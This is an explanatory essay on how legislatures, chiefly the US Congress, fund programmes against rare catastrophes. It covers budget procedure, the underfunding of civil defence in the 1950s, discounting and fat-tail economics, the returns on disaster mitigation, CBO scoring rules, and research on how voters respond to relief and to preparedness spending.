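# How legislatures fund large programmes to prevent rare catastrophes

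## How a legislature pays for protection against rare disasters

Legislatures fund protection against rare disasters through the ordinary yearly budget process, and they often grant far less than the government requests. In March 1951 President Harry Truman asked the US Congress for $403 million for the Federal Civil Defense Administration, a new agency responsible for protecting civilians in an atomic attack. Congress granted $31.75 million, according to *Our Missing Shield*, a history of American civil defence. Well over half of the request was for shelters, but Congress provided no money for them.

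A rare severe hazard is an event that is unlikely in any one year but would kill or ruin many people if it happened, such as a nuclear attack, a bad pandemic or an asteroid strike near a city. A preventive programme spends money before the disaster to make it less likely or less harmful. Such programmes include both mitigation, such as building a sea wall, and preparedness, such as stockpiling vaccine. Relief is money spent after the disaster on helping victims and rebuilding.

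A request to fund a preventive programme goes through the same budget process as any other. Someone can cut it at almost every stage, and several of those cuts leave no public record.

### The American route

An agency starts its budget request about 18 months before the federal fiscal year, which runs from October to September. *The Executive Budget Process* (Fiorentino and Riccard, 2022) describes the early steps. In spring, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, sends agencies instructions that can limit how much they request. For fiscal 2019, OMB told agencies to request no more discretionary money than the previous budget had planned for them, unless it directed otherwise. An agency therefore often makes the first cut to its own plan, before anyone else has seen it.

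The agency submits its request to OMB in early autumn. OMB's examiners review it, and OMB sends back an approved figure, a step known as passback. An agency that dislikes the figure can appeal to OMB's director and sometimes to the president. Congress mostly sees only the result. One exception is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets. By law, it must send Congress a copy of whatever request it makes to OMB, so members can compare the agency's number with the president's.

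The president's budget is due in Congress on the first Monday in February. It binds nobody.

Congress splits the work of creating and funding programmes between two sets of committees. Authorising committees write the laws that create programmes. These laws may set a spending ceiling, but they provide no money, and Saturno and Lynch (2022) point out in *The Appropriations Process* that Congress need not fund everything it has authorised. An authorising committee can therefore limit a programme by setting a low ceiling, or block it by declining to create it, but cannot ensure that it is funded. In an April 1952 letter to Congress, President Truman called the civil defence law good legislation but complained that the programme had been "starved for lack of adequate appropriations" (Truman Library, 1952).

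An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit a stated sum, and the appropriations committees of the House and Senate write it. Before the committees consider individual programmes, Congress normally sets a total for the year in a budget resolution, and each committee divides that total among its 12 subcommittees. The Commerce, Justice, Science subcommittee, for example, has to fund the Department of Justice, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) under one ceiling. When the ceiling is tight, more money for one agency means less for others in the same bill. A preventive programme therefore competes for money with the other programmes under its subcommittee, which may have little to do with the hazard it addresses.

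The subcommittee does most of the line-by-line work. It studies the request, usually questions agency officials at a hearing, and then works from a draft its chair has written. Members can amend the draft in the subcommittee and again in the full committee. The committee also writes a report explaining how it wants agencies to use the money. The report is generally not law, but agencies tend to follow it because the same committee will judge next year's request.

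The House and Senate debate bills under quite different rules. In the House, the Rules Committee picks which amendments members may offer, so a member who wants to restore or remove a programme's money needs that committee's permission. Debate on each amendment usually lasts ten minutes. No Senate committee screens amendments this way. Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes out of 100, so a minority can hold up a whole bill and gain some bargaining power over its contents. The chambers must then agree on one text, either by trading amendments or in a conference committee. The conferees come from the appropriations committees, so the people who wrote the two versions also settle the final sum.

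After the president signs, OMB releases the money in portions, usually by quarter or by project, and sometimes attaches conditions. The executive generally may not spend less than Congress voted. A president can ask Congress to cancel funds and may freeze them for 45 days of session while Congress decides. If Congress does nothing, the agency gets the money. The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) explains how a president can get around this rule by asking so late in the fiscal year that the money expires during the freeze.

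President Donald Trump did so in September 2026 with about $810 million, most of it for services to refugees and migrant children. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found the cancellation illegal, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*. A year earlier, though, the Supreme Court had declined to block a similar cancellation of $4.9 billion in foreign aid. A preventive programme funded by one-year appropriations could lose money in the same way. Funds that Congress makes available until spent are safer because they don't expire.

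### Kinds of money

All of this concerns discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year. Mandatory spending, such as Social Security pensions, continues under a standing law until Congress changes it. The difference matters to a programme that needs steady money for decades, because when Congress fails to act, a mandatory programme usually carries on and a discretionary one stops.

A supplemental appropriation is money the U.S. Congress votes outside the regular annual bills, usually for an emergency. Congress funded civil defence this way in the *Third Supplemental Appropriation Act, 1951* (1951). The act provided $1.75 million to run the civil defence agency, $25 million to match state spending on medical supplies and training, and $5 million of working capital for bulk purchases. It also gave the Post Office $152 million to cover higher railway charges for carrying mail, nearly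 five times the civil defence total.

Congress rarely finishes its regular spending bills on time. For fiscal years 1977 to 2022, it enacted all of them before the year began only four times, most recently for fiscal 1997, by Saturno and Lynch's count. When it is late, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, mostly at the previous year's funding level. International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits* reported that none of the 12 bills for fiscal 2027 had become law at the end of November 2026, and that a stopgap was due to run out on 11 December.

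Stopgaps do little harm to a programme that needs the same money as last year. They are much worse for a new one, because most of them bar agencies from starting anything new. Congress can make an exception for a named programme by writing an "anomaly" into the stopgap. The White House was seeking a $5 billion anomaly for Golden Dome, Trump's missile defence initiative. A small agency with a new idea will find it harder to get one, so its programme can be delayed by a year without anyone having voted against it.

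Reconciliation is a procedure for changing taxes and mandatory spending to meet the targets in a budget resolution. Limits on debate let such a bill pass the Senate by a simple majority. A reconciliation bill can also fund work that annual bills normally cover. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 moved $69 billion out of reconciliation and back into the regular budget, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), an analysis by the Washington law firm Akin.

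### Where the finance ministry does the cutting

In a parliamentary system such as the UK's, the government makes most cuts to proposed spending before the legislature sees the plans. In a spending review, the Treasury (the finance ministry) negotiates with each department and sets its spending limits, usually for several years at once. The government then submits its spending plans, called Estimates, to the House of Commons. Only ministers may propose spending. Other members can propose reducing a sum but not raising it. The House almost never changes the Estimates, partly because the government normally has a majority there and a defeat over spending would cast doubt on whether the government could stay in office.

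A British official who wants a larger vaccine stockpile has to persuade the Treasury and the cabinet. An American official has to persuade the Office of Management and Budget, but a few dozen legislators who don't answer to the president can then add money it refused or cut money it approved. It is unclear which system is better for prevention. A British government that supports a programme can commit money for years with little risk of amendment, but if the government is unconvinced, the programme's supporters have almost nowhere to appeal.

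The American and British systems also differ in what they make public. Truman's request for $403 million and Congress's appropriation of $31.75 million are both on the public record. A British department's opening bid to the Treasury usually stays private, and Parliament approves what the government puts before it. The sum voted would therefore be near 100% of the sum requested every year, and comparing the two would reveal very little.

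### The funding ratio and its limits

The funding ratio is the sum appropriated divided by the sum requested for the same programme and period. For civil defence in 1951 it is 31.75 divided by 403, or just under 8%. Inflation cancels out, so the ratio can be used to compare the 1950s with the 2020s, and a very low ratio shows that a legislature turned down most of what the executive officially requested. But the ratio is a poor guide to how well a country protected itself, and the civil defence figures in *Our Missing Shield* show why.

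Over fiscal 1951 to 1953, Truman requested a little over $1.5 billion for civil defence and Congress voted $150.1 million, or about 10%. Over the next five years, President Dwight Eisenhower requested $564.3 million and Congress voted $296.1 million, or 52%. The share rose mostly because Eisenhower requested roughly a fifth as much per year as Truman, and left out shelter construction. The average amount Congress voted rose only from about $50 million a year to about $59 million.

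An administration can cut nearly all of a programme before asking the legislature to fund it. In December 1956 Val Peterson, then head of the civil defence agency, gave Eisenhower a plan for shelters across the country at an estimated $32 billion, or $3.2 billion a year if construction took ten years. While the White House considered the plan, the administration asked Congress for $150 million for fiscal 1958, about $3 billion less than one year of the plan would cost. Congress approved $39.3 million, which was 26% of the request and a little over 1% of the plan's annual cost.

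An agency that expects a cut has a reason to ask for more than it needs, and a committee that suspects padding has a reason to cut, so a low ratio of appropriations to requests can also overstate the real shortfall. It is hard to tell from outside how much padding a given request contained. During the 1950 hearings, the Truman administration had in mind a federal contribution of $1.125 billion to a three-year shelter programme; by September 1951 the federal share was $865 million. The first figure may have been generous, but the agency may just as well have changed the design or learned more from its surveys of existing buildings.

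The $250 million for shelters in the 1951 request was a first instalment. Truman argued in his 1952 letter that building shelters and filling stockpiles would cost far more than maintaining them, so the early requests for such a programme are naturally the largest. A legislature that grants a third of the money in the first year and the rest over the next four has delayed the programme, and whether the delay matters depends on when the disaster comes. The share of the request granted in the first year would be the same if the legislature never granted the rest.

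Adding up several years does not fully solve this problem, because an agency that does not get an instalment tends to ask for it again, and the total then counts it twice. The 1951 act became law on 2 June, four weeks before that fiscal year ended on 30 June. Less than three weeks later, Truman sent Congress the next request, for $535 million, again including $250 million for shelters, and Congress voted about $75 million. If the shelter instalment is counted only once, Congress voted about 16% of the two requests combined, which is twice the figure for 1951 alone but still very low.

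The ratio of appropriation to request can also exceed 100% when the legislature adds no money, because the executive has asked for less. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the Trump administration requested $853.9 million for NIST for fiscal 2027, compared with $1,847.1 million in fiscal 2026, even though the request included an increase for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If Congress repeated the 2026 sum, the ratio would be 216%. Without the roughly $663 million of 2026 money for one-time projects that Congress had specified, it would still be 139%. A funding ratio is therefore worth quoting only alongside the previous year's appropriation and, where an estimate exists, the cost of the full plan.

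## How the value of prevention is estimated and what budget rules leave out

Whether Congress was wrong to refuse most of Truman's civil defence request depends on what the programme would have been worth. Economists usually estimate the worth of a preventive programme, whether it concerns floods, pandemics or AI safety research, by multiplying three numbers:

*yearly benefit = annual probability of the disaster × loss if it happens × share of the loss avoided*

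Suppose a disaster that would cost $500 billion has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and a programme would cut the loss by 20%. The programme is worth 0.01 × $500 billion × 0.20, or $1 billion a year. The value is the same if the programme instead cuts the probability by a fifth, from 1% to 0.8%.

If the programme works by reducing the loss, it saves $100 billion in a year when the disaster happens and nothing in any other year. The $1 billion annual saving is an average that no actual year brings. With a 1% chance of disaster each year, the chance of ten years passing without one is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. Even if the estimate is exactly right, the programme will most likely have saved nothing a decade after the legislature pays for it.

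Because the benefits are spread over many years, economists discount them, which means counting a dollar received later as worth less than a dollar today. At a discount rate of r, a dollar received in t years is worth 1/(1 + r)^t today. The table shows the total of 50 years of benefits at two discount rates, for the same $500 billion loss and 20% reduction.

| Annual probability | Chance of no disaster in ten years | Value today at 2% | Value today at 7% |
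|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | $3.1 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 0.5% | 95% | $15.7 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 1% | 90% | $31.4 billion | $13.8 billion |
| 2% | 82% | $62.8 billion | $27.6 billion |

If the programme costs $10 billion at the start, it is worth buying under both discount rates at a 1% probability and under neither at 0.1%. At 0.5%, whether it is worth buying depends on the discount rate.

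US analysts have used both high and low discount rates. *Potential Cost Savings from the Pre-Disaster Mitigation Program* (Beider, 2007) was written for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan agency for estimating what bills will cost. It explains that the Office of Management and Budget required a rate of 7% after inflation, roughly what private investment earned before tax, while a 2005 study of disaster grants used 2%. CBO would have used about 2.5%, the rate the government then paid to borrow for 20 years. Raising the rate from 2% to 7% cut the estimated return on flood projects from $4.60 per dollar to $2.00.

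Analysts also disagree about whether to discount future deaths. The 2005 study did not, on the grounds that saving a life in 40 years is as worthwhile as saving one now. Beider objected that under this approach it is always better to wait, because a later project would save the same number of lives at a lower cost in today's money.

### Few past events and very large losses

Historical records are little help in estimating the probability of the rarest hazards. If a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the chance of 50 years without one is 95%. At 1% a year it is 61%, and at 2% it is still 36%. Fifty years without a disaster is therefore compatible with every row of the table, although the programme is worth 20 times as much in the last row as in the first. Analysts have to estimate the probability from models or expert judgement, and people can reasonably dispute their estimates.

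The size of the loss is just as hard to estimate, and the worst cases can outweigh all the others. A hazard might have a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a $100 billion loss, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss. Each adds $1 billion to the average yearly loss, so the total depends on how many of these cases the analyst includes. If the probabilities shrink more slowly than the losses grow, the least likely cases matter most. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly like this.

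Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, analysed an extreme version of the problem in an argument that economists call the dismal theorem. Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so analysts must estimate the spread from limited data. Allowing for that uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely than they would be if the spread were known, and Weitzman found that the tails of the distribution stay fat even as analysts learn from new data. The theorem also uses the common assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, with no upper limit as their consumption approaches zero. Together these make the expected value of protecting a little future consumption infinite, which implies that people should give up almost everything today to protect it.

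William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions. The infinity disappears if an extra dollar has some maximum value however poor people are, or if the probability of ruin falls fast enough. A society that valued consumption as the theorem assumes would spend nearly all its income to remove a minuscule chance of ruin from an asteroid, and no society does. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, defended the argument without relying on a literal infinity. An analyst can always cap the possible loss, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap, and there is little evidence for choosing one.

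Nordhaus's objection removes the absurd recommendation, but it doesn't give a budget office a number for the worst case. A single estimate of the benefit of preventing a very rare disaster deserves little trust unless the analyst also shows how it changes under other plausible ceilings.

### Why catastrophes cannot be valued one at a time

The basic formula values each programme separately. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this can give the wrong answer when the disasters and the cost of averting them are large compared with the economy.

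In the simplest case, two catastrophes are certain to strike at a future date, and each would halve consumption. A government can avert either one by giving up 35% of consumption both today and at that date. Welfare is the sum, over the two dates, of minus one divided by consumption, so a given loss reduces welfare more when people are already poor. Welfare values closer to zero are better.

| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
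|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Averting exactly one of the two catastrophes is best, even though averting either one alone is worth 40% of consumption and costs 35%. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would consider each separately and recommend averting both. But once people have paid to avert the first, they are poorer and a further sacrifice hurts more. Averting the second is then worth only 33% of what they have left, which is less than it costs.

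The threat of one catastrophe also raises the value of averting the other. If only one existed, averting it would be worth 33% of consumption instead of 40%, because people would be richer when it struck.

Many small catastrophes can have the same effect as a few large ones. Martin and Pindyck give an example in which averting each catastrophe on a long list is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. The best choice is to avert only 17, 9 or 6 of them, depending on how quickly the value of an extra dollar rises as people get poorer. A government also cannot safely begin with the worst danger and work down. In another of their examples, the best choice is to avert the second and third catastrophes but not the first, even though averting the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost.

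These results depend on how one models the costs. Martin and Pindyck assume that averting a catastrophe permanently lowers the level of consumption. If costs and benefits both changed the growth rate of consumption instead, the ordinary rule would work, though they find that assumption less reasonable. The ordinary rule also works for a few small projects, such as a dam. Most single requests to an appropriations committee are small in this sense, so the difficulty arises mainly when someone adds up everything a country might do. Congress is poorly organised for that because different subcommittees handle asteroid telescopes, vaccine stockpiles and flood grants.

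### Estimated returns on mitigation

The best-known American estimates come from the National Institute of Building Sciences, a nonprofit that the federal government chartered in 1974. Its *Mitigation Saves* (2020) gives national average benefits of $11 per dollar for adopting building codes, $6 for federal mitigation grants, and $4 each for building beyond the code, retrofitting buildings, and retrofitting lifelines such as water and power systems. Benefits vary widely around these averages. For building retrofits alone, they range from $2 to $13 per dollar, depending on the hazard.

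The grant figure, which covers 23 years of federal grants, is the most relevant to a legislature because the legislature votes the money. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimated the losses that the funded projects would prevent, discounted them at the government's cost of borrowing, and divided by what the projects cost. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that $27 billion of grants produced $158 billion of benefits, including $68 billion of avoided deaths and injuries, $58 billion of avoided property damage, and $13 billion of avoided living expenses and business interruption. Avoiding deaths and injuries is a strong reason to spend the money, but it brings little of it back to the Treasury. Without that category, the benefits are about $3.30 per dollar of grants.

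EESI's *It's Payback Time* reports that an earlier, 2005 version of the study put the return on federal grants at $4 per dollar spent. The later study counts more kinds of benefit, including avoided costs of insurance administration and urban search and rescue, according to a 2018 summary by the National Institute of Building Sciences. Its higher ratio therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the projects had improved.

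The 2005 study based its results on a detailed analysis of 89 projects, which made up under 2% of the total by number and 13.5% by cost. Beider reworked those results by discounting lives as well as property and giving larger projects more weight. Beider then applied the revised ratios to 317 projects that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had funded under its Pre-Disaster Mitigation programme, and estimated about $3 of avoided losses per dollar spent.

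The estimates for earthquake projects show how imprecise such figures can be. At a 7% discount rate, Beider's adjusted version of the study implied a return of 40 cents per dollar, while communities' own grant applications implied $5.00. Beider thought the true return was probably in between, since the sample may have been unrepresentative by chance and FEMA was still revising the software used for the applications.

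CBO's *Federal Spending for Flood Adaptations* (2024) estimated that each dollar spent on projects such as levees and raising houses could prevent $2 to $3 of damage on average, which is closer to Beider's figure than to the building institute's. All these ratios, including the much-quoted estimate that $1 of preparedness saves about $15, are for natural hazards that strike somewhere in the United States fairly often. They are good evidence for more mitigation of floods and storms, but weak evidence about a pandemic or a nuclear attack.

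### What the official score counts

Prevention that saves society $3 does not necessarily save the government $3. Beider estimated the federal savings from the 317 projects, which had received $310 million in federal money. The projects would prevent about $42 million of property damage a year for 50 years. If federal relief fell in proportion to the damage, the government would spend roughly $10 million to $20 million less each year. At a 2.5% discount rate, those savings are worth about $280 million to $570 million today, so the government's net result would range from a loss of about $30 million to a gain of about $260 million. Beider judged the grants cost-effective on budgetary grounds alone.

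Congress could not have used most of those savings to offset the cost of the grants. Scoring is the official estimate of how a bill will affect the budget. Under the scoring rules, avoided spending on discretionary disaster relief doesn't count, because a future Congress has to approve that relief and may choose any amount. Savings in federal flood insurance sometimes count, since that spending is mandatory.

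When CBO scores a bill that authorises discretionary spending, it compares the bill with current law, which contains no appropriations for future years. Relief for a hurricane in 2031 is not yet in the law, so CBO cannot count a reduction in that relief as a saving from building a levee now.

CBO also publishes a baseline, a ten-year projection of the whole budget, which wouldn't help the case for the levee either. For discretionary programmes, the law requires CBO to take the latest appropriation and add inflation. In 2022 Congress provided $18.8 billion for the Disaster Relief Fund, the largest source of federal disaster aid, so CBO projected $23.5 billion for 2032, regardless of the storms it expected. CBO's *Expected Costs of Damage From Hurricane Winds and Storm-Related Flooding* put the federal share of hurricane damage at $17 billion a year, but CBO can't use such an estimate of expected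 losses under the baseline rules.

Cost estimates normally stop after ten years, which further disadvantages durable projects. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, a group concerned with federal debt, points out that raised houses and sea walls may last for decades. In the worked example above, the first ten years would include most of the construction cost but only about 29% of the programme's 50-year value, discounted at 2%.

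CBO can estimate effects further ahead if Congress asks. In *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), it told the House Budget Committee that it could estimate the present value of the long-term effects of health measures, including gene therapies and preventive services, where practicable.

### Spending caps and emergency money

Congress sometimes sets a legal cap on discretionary spending, as it did for fiscal 2024 and 2025. Prevention money in the regular bills counts against the cap, but relief that Congress designates as emergency spending does not, so members can vote for relief without cutting anything else. CBO's *H.R. 7148, Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026) notes that no cap applied for fiscal 2026. That weakened this bias against prevention for the year, although CBO still listed disaster relief and emergency money separately from base spending.

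Congress appropriated $381 billion for the Disaster Relief Fund from 1992 to 2021, and by CBO's count nearly three-quarters of it came through supplemental appropriations rather than the regular annual bills. In 2005, when Hurricane Katrina struck, the share was 97%. The fund still depends on supplementals even when Congress grants FEMA's full regular request. The Congressional Research Service's *Disaster Relief Fund State of Play* finds that Congress has met or exceeded the request every year since fiscal 2023, but that FEMA has still begun each year expecting to run short.

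Emergency spending covers much more than disaster relief. The Cato Institute's *$15 Trillion Emergency Spending Loophole* counts more than $12.5 trillion of it since 1991, including money for wars and the COVID-19 pandemic, plus $2.5 trillion of interest. The institute advocates smaller government, but its estimate that 9% of federal budget authority carried the emergency label is still striking.

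Emergency spending can also be planned years ahead. About $37 billion of the emergency money for fiscal 2026 in CBO's estimate came from laws passed years earlier, including the 2021 infrastructure act. A majority that wanted to protect a preventive programme from a cap could probably label it emergency spending too.

FEMA's Hazard Mitigation Grant Program already funds some prevention. After a declared disaster, it gives the affected state a sum equal to a percentage of certain relief spending. In 2021 FEMA was still spending about $400 million on places hit by the 2005 hurricanes, largely to prevent future floods. Because the grants depend on a disaster having occurred, they can help a state that has just flooded build better defences, but a hazard that has not yet struck generates no grants.

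### Reasons for caution and proposals for change

Counting expected savings in full would be risky. In the example of the $1 billion-a-year programme, if the federal government would bear the entire loss from the disaster, Congress could count ten years of expected savings and spend $10 billion on something else without raising the official deficit. In about nine decades out of ten, the disaster would not have come even without the programme, and the real deficit would be $10 billion larger. In roughly one decade out of ten, the programme would save $100 billion. These savings would offset the extra spending on average only if the 1% estimate was right, and every agency seeking money would have a reason to argue for a higher figure, such as 2%.

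Beider raises more practical doubts. State and local governments might have built some of the projects without federal help, in which case the ratios overstate how much protection the grants bought. Federal money might also encourage them to do more. Returns could fall as communities use up the best opportunities, or rise if disasters become more frequent.

The Preventive Health Savings Act would let budget leaders in Congress ask CBO to estimate savings from preventive health care in years 11 to 30, but members could not use those estimates to meet budget rules, according to congress.wiki's *Preventive Health Savings Act* (2025). The bill covers only preventive health care, so it might apply to a vaccination programme but not to a sea wall. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2025, and Senator Angus King introduced a Senate version that November. Congress Docket's *Preventive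 Health Savings Act* (2025) lists no step for the House bill beyond its referral to the Budget Committee.

According to an analysis of the Senate version on congress.wiki, estimates 20 or 30 years ahead may be inaccurate, and committee leaders could choose which measures get a favourable estimate. Congress may also ignore a number outside the official total. In its January 2026 estimate, CBO projected that cancelling $11.7 billion for the Internal Revenue Service would reduce tax revenue by $38.6 billion over ten years. It reported the loss in a note below a spending table and left it out of the totals in both of the estimate's tables.

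In June 2026 Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, asked CBO how much the federal government would save for every dollar it spent on flood adaptation (Senate Budget Committee, *Merkley Asks CBO to Detail How Investing in Flood Adaptations Can Affect* the federal budget). CBO's 2024 estimate of $2 to $3 per dollar counts avoided damage to everyone, not just the federal government. An answer would give members a better idea of the return to the Treasury, but it would not by itself change how CBO scores a bill.

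The Cato Institute wants to tighten the rules for emergency money instead. Congress would have to keep to the definition of an emergency, offset the spending with savings elsewhere, and oversee it more closely. This would put relief and prevention on more equal terms by making relief harder to fund. It would add nothing to preventive budgets, and Congress could cut those budgets to pay for relief after a large disaster.

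## What voters reward and what legislators believe they reward

Congress could change the budget rules that favour relief over prevention. Political scientists often explain its failure to do so by arguing that voters reward politicians for sending money after a flood but not for paying for a levee that prevents one. Much of the evidence for this comes from a single study of American presidential elections. Later surveys suggest that voters like prevention much more than the election results imply.

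### Votes for relief

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched federal disaster spending in each county to that county's results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Their relief category consists mostly of direct payments, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Their preparedness category covers all spending before a disaster, including flood-control works, emergency planning and firefighter training.

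From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 prices. The imbalance grew. In the three years before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for each dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent 1 cent, or 5 cents counting a new firefighter grant programme that was mostly aimed at terrorism.

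Healy and Malhotra estimated how the vote share of the president's party changed with the money per person a county had received over the previous three years. They controlled for the damage the county had suffered and the party's previous vote share. They also used county fixed effects to remove whatever stays the same about a county, such as lying on a flood plain or leaning Republican, and year fixed effects to remove whatever affected the whole country at that election, such as a recession. The estimate therefore comes from counties whose spending rose or fell relative to the national trend.

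Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points. Each extra vote cost an estimated $27,000 in relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and too small to distinguish from zero.

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure", but in their data relief won votes only when it was paid to individuals, not when it went to communities, such as through grants for clearing debris. Voters may have been rewarding money they received, whatever it was for. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters would reward a grant for raising their house, for example. Kriner and Reeves (2012), in *The Influence of Federal Spending on Presidential Elections*, found that voters rewarded the president's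 party for increases in federal spending of all kinds in their communities, especially in battleground states.

Some of the link between relief and votes may also exist because administrations send more relief to places that already support them. Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party received more relief, and each extra percentage point of vote share was associated with 1.8% more money. Healy and Malhotra controlled for the previous vote, but their estimate would still overstate relief's effect on votes if an administration steered money to places where it already expected to gain. Taheri Hosseinkhani (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters*, called this research deeply divided, with some researchers finding that voters punish incumbents for disaster damage and others that they reward them for relief.

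The results also concern presidents, but Congress votes the money. When Healy and Malhotra repeated the analysis for Senate elections, the effect of preparedness was again near zero, but the estimates were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. Kriner and Reeves note that earlier research on Congress mostly found no electoral reward for local federal spending of any kind. If that is right, voters give members of Congress little reason to prefer relief to prevention, though members may believe otherwise.

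### Where the $15 estimate comes from

The much-quoted estimate that $1 of preparedness saves about $15 comes from the same study. Healy and Malhotra reached it in four steps.

1. They compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles. Spending 1% more went with 0.105% less damage in the current cycle.
2. Damage across the country averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so a 0.105% reduction is worth $49.4 million.
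3. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% of it is $6.7 million. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 saved per dollar in a single election cycle.
4. Protection lasts longer than four years, but it wears out, and later savings have to be discounted. They assumed 6% depreciation and 4% interest a year, which means that each cycle's saving counts for about two-thirds of the one before. Adding up all future cycles gives roughly $15.

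Healy and Malhotra's standard error implies a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13 for the $7.37 saved in one cycle, and the $15 total is uncertain in the same proportion. The $7.37 figure is also an average over past projects, so the next dollar spent might save less.

Like the other estimated returns on mitigation, this one doesn't carry over directly to rare catastrophes. The damage database includes every event that did at least $50,000 of damage, and 95% of the time a county had at least one such event in the three years before an election. When hazards are that common, a new flood wall faces a flood within a few years. If the government had spent the same money on a hazard that never struck between 1985 and 2004, this method would have shown no saving, even if the spending was wise.

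### Why voters might ignore prevention

Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why relief might win votes when prevention doesn't. The recipient of a relief cheque, a private good, gets all of it and pays only a tiny share of the cost through taxes, whereas the whole town shares the benefits of a public good such as a levee. Voters are also more likely to notice relief, because it follows a disaster already in the news, while few reporters cover culvert inspections.

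Credit for prevention may come too late. A levee that one president funds might not hold back its first serious flood until two presidents later. Even then, residents can't see what the flood would have done without the levee, whereas someone who receives $5,000 for a ruined kitchen knows exactly how much the government helped.

Healy and Malhotra could test only some of these explanations. If delayed credit were the problem, voters should respond better to projects that began and ended within one presidential term, but they did not. This is a weak test, since a levee finished in a president's third year may still not face a flood before the election. Larger preparedness projects won no more votes than small ones, which is some evidence against the visibility explanation, but they had no measure of news coverage. The private-goods explanation fit the results best, because only direct payments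 won votes. They could not test the counterfactual explanation.

Project Impact, a FEMA programme in the late 1990s, suggests that visibility matters. FEMA gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in deciding how to reduce their risks. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9% more favourable to the party in participating counties than elsewhere. FEMA chose the communities, though, and Healy and Malhotra caution that other differences between the counties could account for the gap.

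### How suspicion can block useful prevention

Voters might also punish prevention without being short-sighted or badly informed. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a formal model in which voters are fully rational but politicians have private information about their own motives. In the model, voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

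A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 70% of politicians are honest and 30% are self-serving, among both incumbents and challengers. Honest incumbents want to build a levee only when the town needs one, which is half the time. Self-serving incumbents always want to build one, because the contractors do them favours. Voters can see whether the incumbent builds the levee, but not whether it is worth the money.

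1. If all incumbents did as they wished, 35 honest and 30 self-serving ones would build. Only 54% of the builders would be honest, compared with 70% of challengers, so voters would do well to replace anyone who built.
2. Honest incumbents who want to keep their jobs foresee this and don't build, even where the town needs a levee. Self-serving incumbents also hold back, as long as they value the office more than the favours.
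3. Now nobody builds, so voters learn nothing about who is honest. Incumbents are as likely to be honest as challengers, and voters have no reason to replace them.
4. If one incumbent did build, voters would suspect a self-serving politician, because those gain most from building. Fear of that suspicion keeps everyone else from trying.

Everyone knows that half the towns need a levee, yet no town gets one. Telling these voters that prevention pays $15 for every $1 would change nothing, because they already know that it pays on average but cannot check a particular project. Independent audits might help, as might a rule that distributes the money by formula and does not let the incumbent choose the contractor. Relief raises less suspicion because everyone can see the damage.

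The argument depends on the premise that voters suspect waste or corruption in prevention. Change Research's 2026 poll, *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community*, shows that distrust is common, but not that it takes this form. In the poll, 34% of voters were confident in the federal government's disaster preparedness and 64% were not. Many answers probably reflect opinions of the president, since 63% of Republicans were confident and only 11% of Democrats, with a Republican in the White House. Voters can also doubt that the government is ready for a hurricane without thinking it would steal or squander the money to prepare for one, and some of these doubters presumably want it to spend more.

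### What people say they want

Election results show whether voters rewarded prevention, but not whether they wanted it. Several researchers have since asked them.

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Among the 873 people who received no extra information, the median share for preparedness was 48%. From 1985 to 2010, the federal government spent about 30 times as much on relief as on preparedness, so preparedness received roughly 3% of the combined total.

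Bechtel and Mannino treated 48% as a sign of limited support because it was significantly below half. Comparing it with 3% seems more useful, since there is no reason to think an even split is the right one. Still, people who have to divide money between two good causes may just start near the middle. The answers are fair evidence that the public wants a larger share for prevention than it gets, but they don't reliably show how large a share it wants.

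A different group first read that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave preparation $5.25 million more than the control group, whose average was $44.4 million, but this was still only about half the money. So ignorance of the returns on preparation explains part of people's reluctance, though apparently only a small part. Reading about the government's ability to provide relief made no difference to how much people gave, and neither did having lived through a disaster.

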